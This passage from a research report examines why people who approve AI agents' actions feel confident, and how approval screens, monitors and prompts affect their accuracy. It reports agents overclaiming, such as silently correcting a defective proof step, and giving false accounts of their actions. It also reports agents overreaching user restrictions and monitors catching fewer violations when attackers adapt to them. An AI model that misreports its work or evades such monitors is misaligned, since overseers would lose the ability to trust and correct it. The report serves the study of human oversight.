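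*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people need considerably more evidence before they report a rare target, which corresponds to a higher threshold in the suspicion example, but that they don't reliably become worse at telling targets from other items. The true effect may be smaller than the paper's estimate, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

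*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six. However, the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer at work may not explain the whole difference.

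The radiologists also raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases at work and 27% in the laboratory. With these error rates, 99.6% of "no cancer" readings would be right at work and 86% in the laboratory. The figure is higher at work because cancer is rare there, even though the radiologists missed more than twice as large a share of the cancers at work.

Not every experiment has found that people miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur and colleagues in which radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases equally well however common the disease was, although their confidence ratings shifted. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies in which radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. When told that nine were abnormal, they spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds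 on each normal image, compared with 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were. But *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* reports that accuracy did not differ in chest X-ray studies of this kind, so people who expect few faults can evidently spend less time looking without missing more of them.

Feedback also affects how the threshold shifts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. As these cells became rarer, both groups grew more reluctant to report them when given feedback, but showed little or no change without it. Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect in earlier experiments without feedback. When unethical research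 proposals became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous ones unethical.

Approvers rarely find out immediately whether they were right, and "bad action" is often as hard to define as "unethical proposal". The rarity of bad actions might therefore affect approvers less than the rarity of targets affects people searching for a letter or a gun, or might even make approvers stricter. But many approvers already expect bad actions to be rare, and Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which just knowing that targets were rare made people more reluctant to report one.

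A tester who plants bad actions can also change what approvers expect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added targets to a search for rare letters. People then missed fewer of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how often the added targets matched the real ones. If a tester plants many bad actions of one kind, approvers may catch more of that kind than they normally would.

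### Why approvers feel sure anyway

In visual detection tasks, people tended to be less confident when they answered "absent" than when they answered "present", but the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues were about equally confident when they approved and when they refused. If approving is a judgement that something is absent, something must be offsetting the doubt that usually comes with such judgements.

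Approvers may overestimate what they would notice. Someone looking for a faint pattern knows that it is easy to miss, but an approver may assume that a serious fault would stand out. Such a belief can affect judgement. Mazor describes experiments in which Strack and colleagues led some people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and others the reverse. In a later memory test, people were more likely to say that a word was new if it was of the supposedly memorable kind. They seem to have reasoned that they would have remembered it. An approver who overestimates their own vigilance could similarly become sure that an action is safe because they noticed nothing wrong.

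Approvers also see apparent evidence that an action is safe, such as passed tests or a tidy explanation. They can often keep looking until they are satisfied, whereas the shapes in the 2021 experiments were on screen for a twentieth of a second. Approvers who know that most actions are harmless have another good reason to be confident. But half of the assertions the programmers saw were wrong, so this can't easily explain their confidence unless they expected far fewer errors.

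### An experiment with approvers

Researchers could test whether judging absence is the problem by keeping the task the same and reversing what approval depends on. Suppose an agent asks to delete a series of folders, half of which contain one marked file among many. One group of approvers learns that the mark means "keep", so they should approve if they don't find it. Another group learns that the mark means "expired", so they should approve only if they find it. The mark is equally hard to find for both groups.

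If judging absence makes confidence less informative, people's confidence should be a worse guide to whether they decided correctly when they approve in the first group and when they refuse in the second. If confidence is less informative about approvals in both groups, the cause is more likely to be something about approving itself, such as going along with the agent's proposal. The experiment would need many more participants than most studies of people checking agents have had. Mazor and colleagues planned for 106 people in each of their 2021 experiments to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

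The researchers could also tell half of each group that the mark is easy to spot and the other half that people often miss it. If the first message made people surer that there was no mark without making them more accurate, it would show that people can confidently approve faulty work because they overestimate how well they spot faults. Changing the share of marked folders, and telling people what it is, would show how much of their confidence comes from expecting faults to be rare.

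## How an AI system's advice and record change people's confidence

An approver can feel sure of an action because they trust the agent that proposed it. If 99 of an agent's last 100 proposals were good, a person could reasonably be 99% sure of the next one without reading it, and would be just as sure if it were bad. Experiments on AI advice help explain how people's confidence comes to depend on a system. Most use puzzles, quizzes or diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence about approvals.

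### Automation bias and complacency

People with automation bias may fail to look for evidence that contradicts a system, and may discount any they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two resulting errors, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. An approver makes the first error if they don't notice that an agent's summary leaves out an email the agent is about to send. They make the second if the agent wrongly reports that a folder is empty and they allow the deletion without checking.

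Complacency means monitoring a system too loosely because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They also proposed a single model that explains both problems in terms of attention, although researchers had usually treated the two as separate.

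An approver who writes a report while an agent works, and misses a change in a folder's name, is complacent. If the approver opens the folder, sees photographs, and still accepts the agent's claim that they are temporary files, that is automation bias. People can make either mistake without feeling sure, so a count of errors is evidence of overconfidence only if the researchers also measured confidence.

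*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks like their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that a developer protecting their own project may be less prone to automation bias than a paid tester.

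The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approval prompts often make refusing more work too, since allowing an action takes one click, while refusing it may mean explaining what the agent should do instead.

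### Surer of wrong answers

Some recent experiments measured confidence as well as errors. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. About two thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

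People without the assistant were right on 46% of puzzles and 65% confident, so they were overconfident by about 20 percentage points. People with the assistant were right on 71% of puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which averages about 51% if the two were equally common. They were 77% confident, so they were overconfident by about 26 points. The assistant raised confidence by 12 points but overconfidence by only about six, because it also helped people get more puzzles right.

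People in this experiment rated their confidence only once, at the end, so the results can't show whether they felt equally sure of their right and wrong answers. Summarizing all three of their experiments, Shaw and Nave report that using the AI raised confidence "even following errors". People still tended to adopt wrong advice when they were paid for right answers and given feedback on each answer.

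The increase in confidence can be much larger when the advice is nearly always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their AI system would almost always get wrong.

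In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI were right on 28% of questions and had an average confidence of 29.6. People who could ask the AI were right on 10%, but their average confidence was 75.9. If these ratings are percentages, the first group's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and the second group was overconfident by 66 points. When people stood to win or lose ten cents on each answer, those with AI asked for advice less often and were right on 17%, but their average confidence was still 73.5.

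The 66-point gap shows that people can feel quite sure of an AI's answer when it is wrong. It doesn't measure how much people overrate AI advice in general, because these questions are misleading in the same way as a quiz full of exceptions.

Access to AI also made people much less willing to say that they didn't know. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, before people had given any answer. The share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%, or from 39% to 7% when money was at stake. If approvers react similarly, a ready-made proposal may stop them from noticing that they don't know enough to judge it, and so from opening the folder or asking a colleague.

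AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested people who decided whether to grant parole. Their average confidence was 16.60 without AI, 16.36 with AI advice and 16.46 when the advice came with an explanation of its fairness, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people agreed with the AI in only 59% of cases when it gave no explanation, so any confidence they gained when it agreed with them may have been offset by confidence they lost when it disagreed.

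### Agreement raises confidence

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured the effects of an AI's agreement and disagreement separately. They gave 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, people chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded AI recommendation, and then answered again. The researchers made the recommendation agree with the person's first choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four, whatever that choice was.

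| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Share of diagnoses changed | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Agreement from the AI system raised people's confidence by almost a point, while contradiction barely lowered it. The small drop after contradiction is an average of two opposite changes. In the 176 cases where people kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. A human-sounding voice had no more effect than a mechanical one.

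The researchers interpret the difference between the two columns as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. But part of it would appear in someone with no bias at all. Suppose a person is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives each of the others a 20% chance. They believe that the AI is right 75% of the time, and that it picks each wrong diagnosis equally often. If the AI agrees, the chance that they are right rises to

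0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125) = 90%

If the AI names another diagnosis, the chance that the AI's choice is right becomes

0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.125) = 60%

The person should therefore switch to the new diagnosis and be as confident in it as they were in the old one. Agreement raises their confidence by 30 points and contradiction leaves it unchanged, as in the experiment.

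The people who kept their diagnosis provide better evidence of bias. If the person in the example had started out 80% sure, agreement should have raised their confidence to 96%, and contradiction should have cut it to 53% without making them switch. The fall should therefore have been larger than the rise, but in the experiment it was much smaller, which suggests that these people gave too little weight to the contradiction. The comparison isn't exact, because participants chose whether to switch and the researchers didn't ask them how reliable they thought the AI was.

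Agreement is good evidence only if the AI reached its answer independently. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe earlier research by Rosbach and colleagues, in which an AI estimate sometimes matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour. The match reinforced the mistake, an effect that Rosbach and colleagues call "false confirmation".

An agent's proposal is often not independent of the user's beliefs, because it starts from the user's request. A user who wrongly believes that a folder holds only temporary files may say so in the request. If the agent then proposes to delete the folder, the user may take this as independent confirmation, even though the agent is relying on what the user said. The faster decisions after agreement suggest that the user would be less likely to look again, although the researchers measured decision time, not whether people checked.

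### Borrowing the AI's confidence

People's confidence can also move towards an AI system's stated confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI system, and 40 alone again. In the middle set, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also 80%, while people were right about 64% of the time without its help.

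When people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to 80%. When they worked alone again, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations closer. Their accuracy did not change. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving further towards its confidence level would make their calibration worse. Before they saw the AI, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was not significant while they worked with the AI or afterwards.

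A third of the participants used the AI as an adviser and could revise their answers. Their average confidence was eight points from the AI's for their first answers and three points for their final ones. It was closest to the AI's when they ended up agreeing with the AI's answer. Immediate feedback on whether answers were right weakened the AI's effect on confidence, which is relevant to how firms might help approvers judge themselves.

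The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice alone might have made people surer. It also had no group that saw an AI with a different level of confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some very confident people became less confident, which shows that the AI did not simply make everyone surer. However, regression to the mean could also produce that pattern. An experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI with 60% or 90% confidence would be more convincing.

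Research suggests that an AI's stated confidence can also change people's decisions. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 health professionals who used an AI system to diagnose breast ultrasound images. When the system showed high confidence, the professionals trusted it more and relied on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. When it showed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. The study was small, and participants saw the different versions of the system in a set order.

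In a lie detection test, by contrast, people resisted confident advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of events, such as a car accident, with an AI verdict on whether each was true. People's judgments differed more from the AI's when it was more confident, particularly when it judged that someone was lying. The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone. The response scale may also have contributed, because an answer near the middle is further from an extreme verdict than from a moderate one. Still, an agent's confidence probably won't reassure an approver who has a strong reason to resist what it proposes.

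### When people already have an answer

People who are sure of their own answer are less likely to follow an AI that disagrees. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students did puzzles in which they tried to find the missing panel in a pattern. They answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

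The AI disagreed with the student's first answer in 206 trials. Students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had given the lowest confidence rating and 35.9% of the time when they had given the highest. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but the relationship is strong.

Cohen and colleagues measured people's confidence in an answer they had reached before they saw the AI's, and analysed only cases where the two answers conflicted. In those cases, confident people resisted the AI's advice, which seems to contradict automation bias. But a person who approves an action has ended up agreeing with the agent. Their confidence may come from the agent, so being sure does not necessarily mean they relied on it less.

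Both findings would result if people followed the AI whenever they thought it was more likely to be right than they were. Someone who believes the AI is right 90% of the time will give up a conflicting answer they are 60% sure of, but not one they are 95% sure of. Someone with the same trust in the AI but no answer of their own will accept its answer and feel about 90% sure. High confidence would therefore go with resisting the AI when people already have a conflicting answer, and with accepting its answer when they have none.

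Forming an answer first gives people a position to defend, but they do not always defend it. More than a third of the most confident students' answers still gave way to the AI's. How readily people give up an answer also varies between tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy made an identification, then saw AI advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. In the symptom experiment, people gave up their answer in nearly half of the cases where the AI contradicted them.

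An approval prompt is usually closer to the film experiment in which advice appeared automatically, because the approver has seldom worked out which command they would have run. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Automation bias is also harder to detect in this setting, because an ordinary approval prompt doesn't record what the approver would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied on such a record, counting a case as automation bias only if a pathologist's own estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the pathologist's final estimate was wrong too.

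Sometimes the approver does have their own answer. Suppose a user wants to delete old branches only on their own machine, and sees a command that clearly affects the shared server. They are in the same position as a student whose answer differs from the AI's, and will probably refuse if they are sure of what they wanted. But this protection depends on the prompt showing the conflict. If the command looks consistent with the request, the approver is more likely to take it as agreement.

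Approvers who base their confidence on the agent's record will be well calibrated as long as the record is accurate and the agent keeps performing as before. But they will have no resolution, meaning that they won't be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because the record is the same for every action. This is how the approver who allowed 1,000 deletions could be 99% sure each time. Relying on the record would also help explain why people feel sure about absences that they have little ability to detect.

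The evidence for this account is incomplete. The film experiment that most resembles an approval prompt did not measure confidence, and the one that measured confidence let people choose whether to see the advice. A direct test would show two groups the same actions, telling one group that the agent had been right 99% of the time and the other 80%. If the first group felt surer than the second but was no surer of good actions than of bad ones, its confidence would be coming from the record. Loconte and colleagues did a similar test, telling people that the AI was either 89% or 54% accurate. People followed the AI more closely when told it was 89% accurate, so a record can affect decisions, but the study did not test whether it makes approvers surer of bad actions.

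Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as incomplete comments did for programmers. In Cohen and colleagues' study, students' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and their average confidence barely changed. When they then saw an explanation or a heatmap of the features behind the answer, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

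### Habituation to harmless prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence. An approver may read the first few prompts closely, find nothing wrong, and allow them. After dozens more, they may click to allow a prompt as soon as they see it. Habituation differs from trust in the agent's record, because a person who trusts the agent may still read an unusual command, while a habituated person may not notice that it is unusual. Habituation may be one reason Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted commands later in a session.

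Privacy notices raise a similar problem, since people see them often and rarely notice any effect of their choice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites research on the cumulative burden of repeated notices and warns that consent fatigue may make additional prompts less effective. This parallel makes it plausible that approvers also become habituated, but the burden on users does not show how many harmful requests they accept.

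Code review provides more direct evidence, although it is slower and more deliberate than answering an approval prompt. *Habituation at the Gate* compared people's earlier reviews of agents' code with their later ones. The share that approved the code rose from 30% to 37%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11% to 6%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment fewer per review than before, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many.

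The researchers see this as a sign of habituation, because they expect someone with justified trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. That expectation is questionable, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent can sensibly spend less time on its work. Approving code also gives a reviewer less to write about than requesting changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if people read as carefully as before. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time the code spent waiting in a queue.

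Many users respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the study covered only reported problems, these figures don't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm.

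Someone who approves an action by reflex has not judged it, so the approval should not count as overconfidence. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. Including confidence ratings given after reflex approvals could make people look badly overconfident about actions they never considered.

Testers should still count a planted action as wrongly approved when the approver clicked without reading the prompt. Suppose approvers allow 80 of 100 planted actions, and answer 50 of those 80 prompts in under a second, too quickly to have read them. All 80 belong in the estimate of how many bad actions get through, but only the other 30 can show whether people who considered an action were too sure of it. A one-second cutoff separates the two groups only roughly, since an experienced approver may recognise a short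 command at a glance, and someone else may stare at a prompt while thinking about something else. A better check is to occasionally ask people what the command they just approved would do.

Someone who turns on automatic approval judges once that the agent is safe enough to work alone, instead of judging hundreds of its actions separately. That one judgement may be overconfident. A tester could check by asking the user how many of the agent's next 1,000 actions they expect to be bad, then comparing the answer with the number found in an audit.

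## How to design the approval screen

The designer of an approval screen decides which facts to show, how to arrange them, what the approver must do besides click, and whether the approver must wait. A good screen helps approvers refuse more bad actions without refusing many more good ones, and makes them less confident when they are wrong. Experiments provide much better evidence about which facts to show than about the other three decisions.

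### Which facts to show

Hossain and colleagues collected their 960 decisions with four approval screens, each used by 20 unpaid volunteers. The proposals came from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, and half of them broke a restriction the user had set.

In the invoice example, the user lets the agent send an auditor the invoice totals but not the raw rows. The simplest screen gave only a short description of the next action. A fuller one added the exact tool, file and recipient. The log screen also quoted the user's restriction and listed the agent's earlier steps in time order, including the one that selected the raw rows. The linked screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but connected them in a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The approver still had to decide whether that broke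 the restriction.

| Screen | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Right decisions | Median time | Workload rating | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

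Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Wrong approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the log instead of the short description, and by only 8.3 more when the researchers linked the same facts.

People also approved slightly fewer good proposals with the fuller screens, so they may have become more cautious in general, but caution alone can't explain the result. With the short description, people refused 45% of bad proposals and 8% of good ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.26. At the same d′, refusing 76% of bad proposals, as people did with the linked screen, would have meant refusing about 29% of good ones, but they refused only 14%.

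The Brier score improved from 0.210 to 0.143. About nine tenths of that improvement again comes from people being right more often, rather than from knowing better which decisions were wrong.

The even split of good and bad proposals also makes the drawbacks of a fuller screen harder to see. Suppose people behave the same way at work, where ten of every 1,000 proposals are bad. Per 1,000 proposals, the linked screen would stop about three more bad actions than the short description, but people would also refuse about 58 more good ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That may be worthwhile for payments or deletions, but probably not for calendar invitations. People might also read less carefully when nearly every proposal is harmless, which would reduce the benefit.

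It may also be worth showing whether an action can be undone and whether people could work out afterwards what had happened, since the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied cared about both. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking the details of an action from a record of what will run, not from the agent's description, and checking again if those details change after approval. Their experiment didn't test either precaution separately.

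### How to arrange the facts

Comparing the log with the linked screen isolates the effect of arrangement. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking the facts lowered wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so arrangement alone may have had no effect on wrong approvals. It did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

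Linking also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases, but haven't tested either.

An approval screen organised around the agent's steps can make poor work look sound. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people try three kinds of summary before building the display that raised confidence without improving accuracy. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

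Whether to include the agent's own explanation seems to depend on the task. In their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations did not improve accuracy. They then gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the AI's explanation answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5% compared with 27.5%), though still fewer than half. Explanations may have helped here because people could check a verbal argument against the question.

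### When the summary is wrong

Every statement of consequences in the four-screen experiment was correct, but at work, software has to identify the consequences, and approvers may trust it when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records an agent's actions and tracks which files came from which. Of 120 proposals that broke a restriction, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and marked six as having too little evidence to judge.

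Even that error rate could cancel the benefit of linking. Suppose people approve 24.2% of the violations that the monitor detects and all of those that it doesn't. They would then approve

0.892 × 24.2% + 0.108 × 100% = 32.4%

of all violations, about the same as with the log. This is a pessimistic case, since some people would notice a problem for themselves and the screen should mark missing evidence as missing. But the monitor can also perform worse. When violations depended on earlier steps, it normally detected 86% of them, but only 75% when attackers adapted to it and 64% when its records were incomplete.

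A summary written by the agent is riskier still, because it may repeat the mistake that made the action bad. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed a mathematical proof with a defective step. Models that approved the proof restated that step in corrected form without mentioning the change. They also wrote that every step had a justification, although the defective one had none. Similarly, an agent that has mistaken a folder of photographs for temporary files might write in its summary that it will delete temporary files.

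People can believe an agent's account of what it did even when the account is wrong. In an early test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items in the cart.

Linking each claim to the underlying record lets approvers check it, although they may not do so. The system can also block clear violations before anyone has to judge them. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Blocking uncertain cases did more damage when records were incomplete, and only 77% of harmless tasks were completed. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what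 evidence is missing.

They also call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. A firm could run its own by planting a bad action with a reassuring but false summary and recording whether approvers open the evidence.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept an answer. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

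Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether forcing people to think would stop them from following bad AI advice. They analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

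When the AI was wrong, people picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 48% of the time with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time without forcing and 27% of the time with it. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time, so forcing undid only part of the harm from bad advice. None of the three forms of forcing was significantly better than the others.

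Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, but most of the questions came with correct advice. That matters less for approvals, because an approver is there to catch the rare bad action. Lower acceptance is a bigger problem. People rated the forced versions as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from forcing, but they also liked the forced versions less than the simple ones.

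For a deletion, the user could decide first by marking which folders the agent may delete before seeing its command. They could then compare the agent's proposal with their own answer. None of these experiments tested this on approval prompts.

### Asking for a reason

A screen can also ask approvers to explain their decision. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with 129 students who had each written a short research proposal. An AI system gave every student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. Half of the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to write a brief reason.

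Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only clicked. They accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% compared with 81%). Judging each suggestion separately seemed to make no difference by itself. Among students who did so without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of another group that had an "accept all" option.

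Writing reasons raised the median time for eight decisions from about two minutes to five among students who didn't accept everything. The extra time may have helped, or the request for reasons may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of reasoning.

Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Students could also reject a suggestion for the wrong reason. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory, but only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned that its facts were wrong or doubtful. More of them objected that the theory didn't fit their argument. An approver who refuses a planted action may likewise have missed the fault, and might approve the next action with the same fault.

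More specific questions don't necessarily work better. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

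People asked to consider assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than those asked to consider a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Overall workload was similar in all groups, but these conflicting results are a poor reason to add a question.

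### Asking how sure someone is, or what they have seen

Asking approvers how sure they are helps measure an approval process, but it is a poor way to find faults. In most of the experiments on people checking AI work, confidence hardly differed between right and wrong approvals. The screen could instead ask for evidence that would have been different if the work were faulty.

Suppose an agent asks to deploy the billing program that ignores refunds. The supplied tests pass because none of them includes a refund.

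One version of the screen includes the question "How sure are you that this program is correct?" An approver who has seen an incorrect program pass its tests answers 95%, as they would have for a correct program, and approves it.

Another version reads, "The program should subtract refunds. What balance did you see after a refund?" An approver who hasn't tried a refund can't answer, so they enter a $40 charge and a $40 refund. The balance is $40 instead of zero, and they refuse to approve.

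Probability explains why the two questions differ. Suppose 5% of such programs ignore refunds. Correct and faulty programs both pass the supplied tests, so the chance of this fault after they pass is still

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 5%

A faulty program fails the refund test, but the approver may misread the result. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants misread such evidence one time in seven. If approvers do the same here, the chance of the fault after they judge the refund test a success is

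0.05 × 1/7 / (0.05 × 1/7 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.7%

When an agent's action would affect a folder, the screen could include a question about what the most recently changed file contains. Someone who opens that file and finds a family photograph has a reason to refuse that a confidence rating would not have given them.

A general question, such as "What would show that this is wrong?", relies on the approver to think of refunds. Most people who missed a defect in the coding experiment never tested a specific risk, so they might have answered this question by rerunning the supplied tests. A specific question solves that problem, but only for the faults it covers. The agent shouldn't write the specific question alone, because an agent that overlooked refunds may also leave them out of the question. Taking the question from the user's original request is safer.

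Tao and colleagues propose asking people what evidence they should seek, but they didn't test this, and none of the experiments here compared an evidence question with a confidence question. The way people's checks failed suggests that evidence questions could help, but doesn't prove it. A fair test would use the same actions for both questions and include a third group that writes an answer of similar length about something irrelevant, to control for the extra time.

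### When to slow the approver down

A pause can help if the approver has something to examine during it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment that made people wait ten seconds after seeing an AI recommendation whenever their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. With the wait, they relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate final decisions. When trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation did not help.

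Slowing people down when they trust an AI system highly could help with approvals they feel sure about, since they're least likely to question those. But trusting a system isn't the same as being confident in one approval, and nobody in the experiment was answering an agent's prompts all day. At 100 prompts a day, a ten-second pause on each would add up to nearly 17 minutes, and people might learn to look away until the button works. It therefore makes sense to add pauses only to selected prompts.

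Reducing the number of prompts to make room for slower decisions doesn't necessarily lead to more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced their prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action, and they didn't reliably save time once setting the rules was included.

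Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when asked, so the rules themselves were not the main problem. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show the cause.

### What researchers have tested

Only some of these proposals have evidence from approval prompts.

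| Proposal | Tested on approval prompts? | Result or nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
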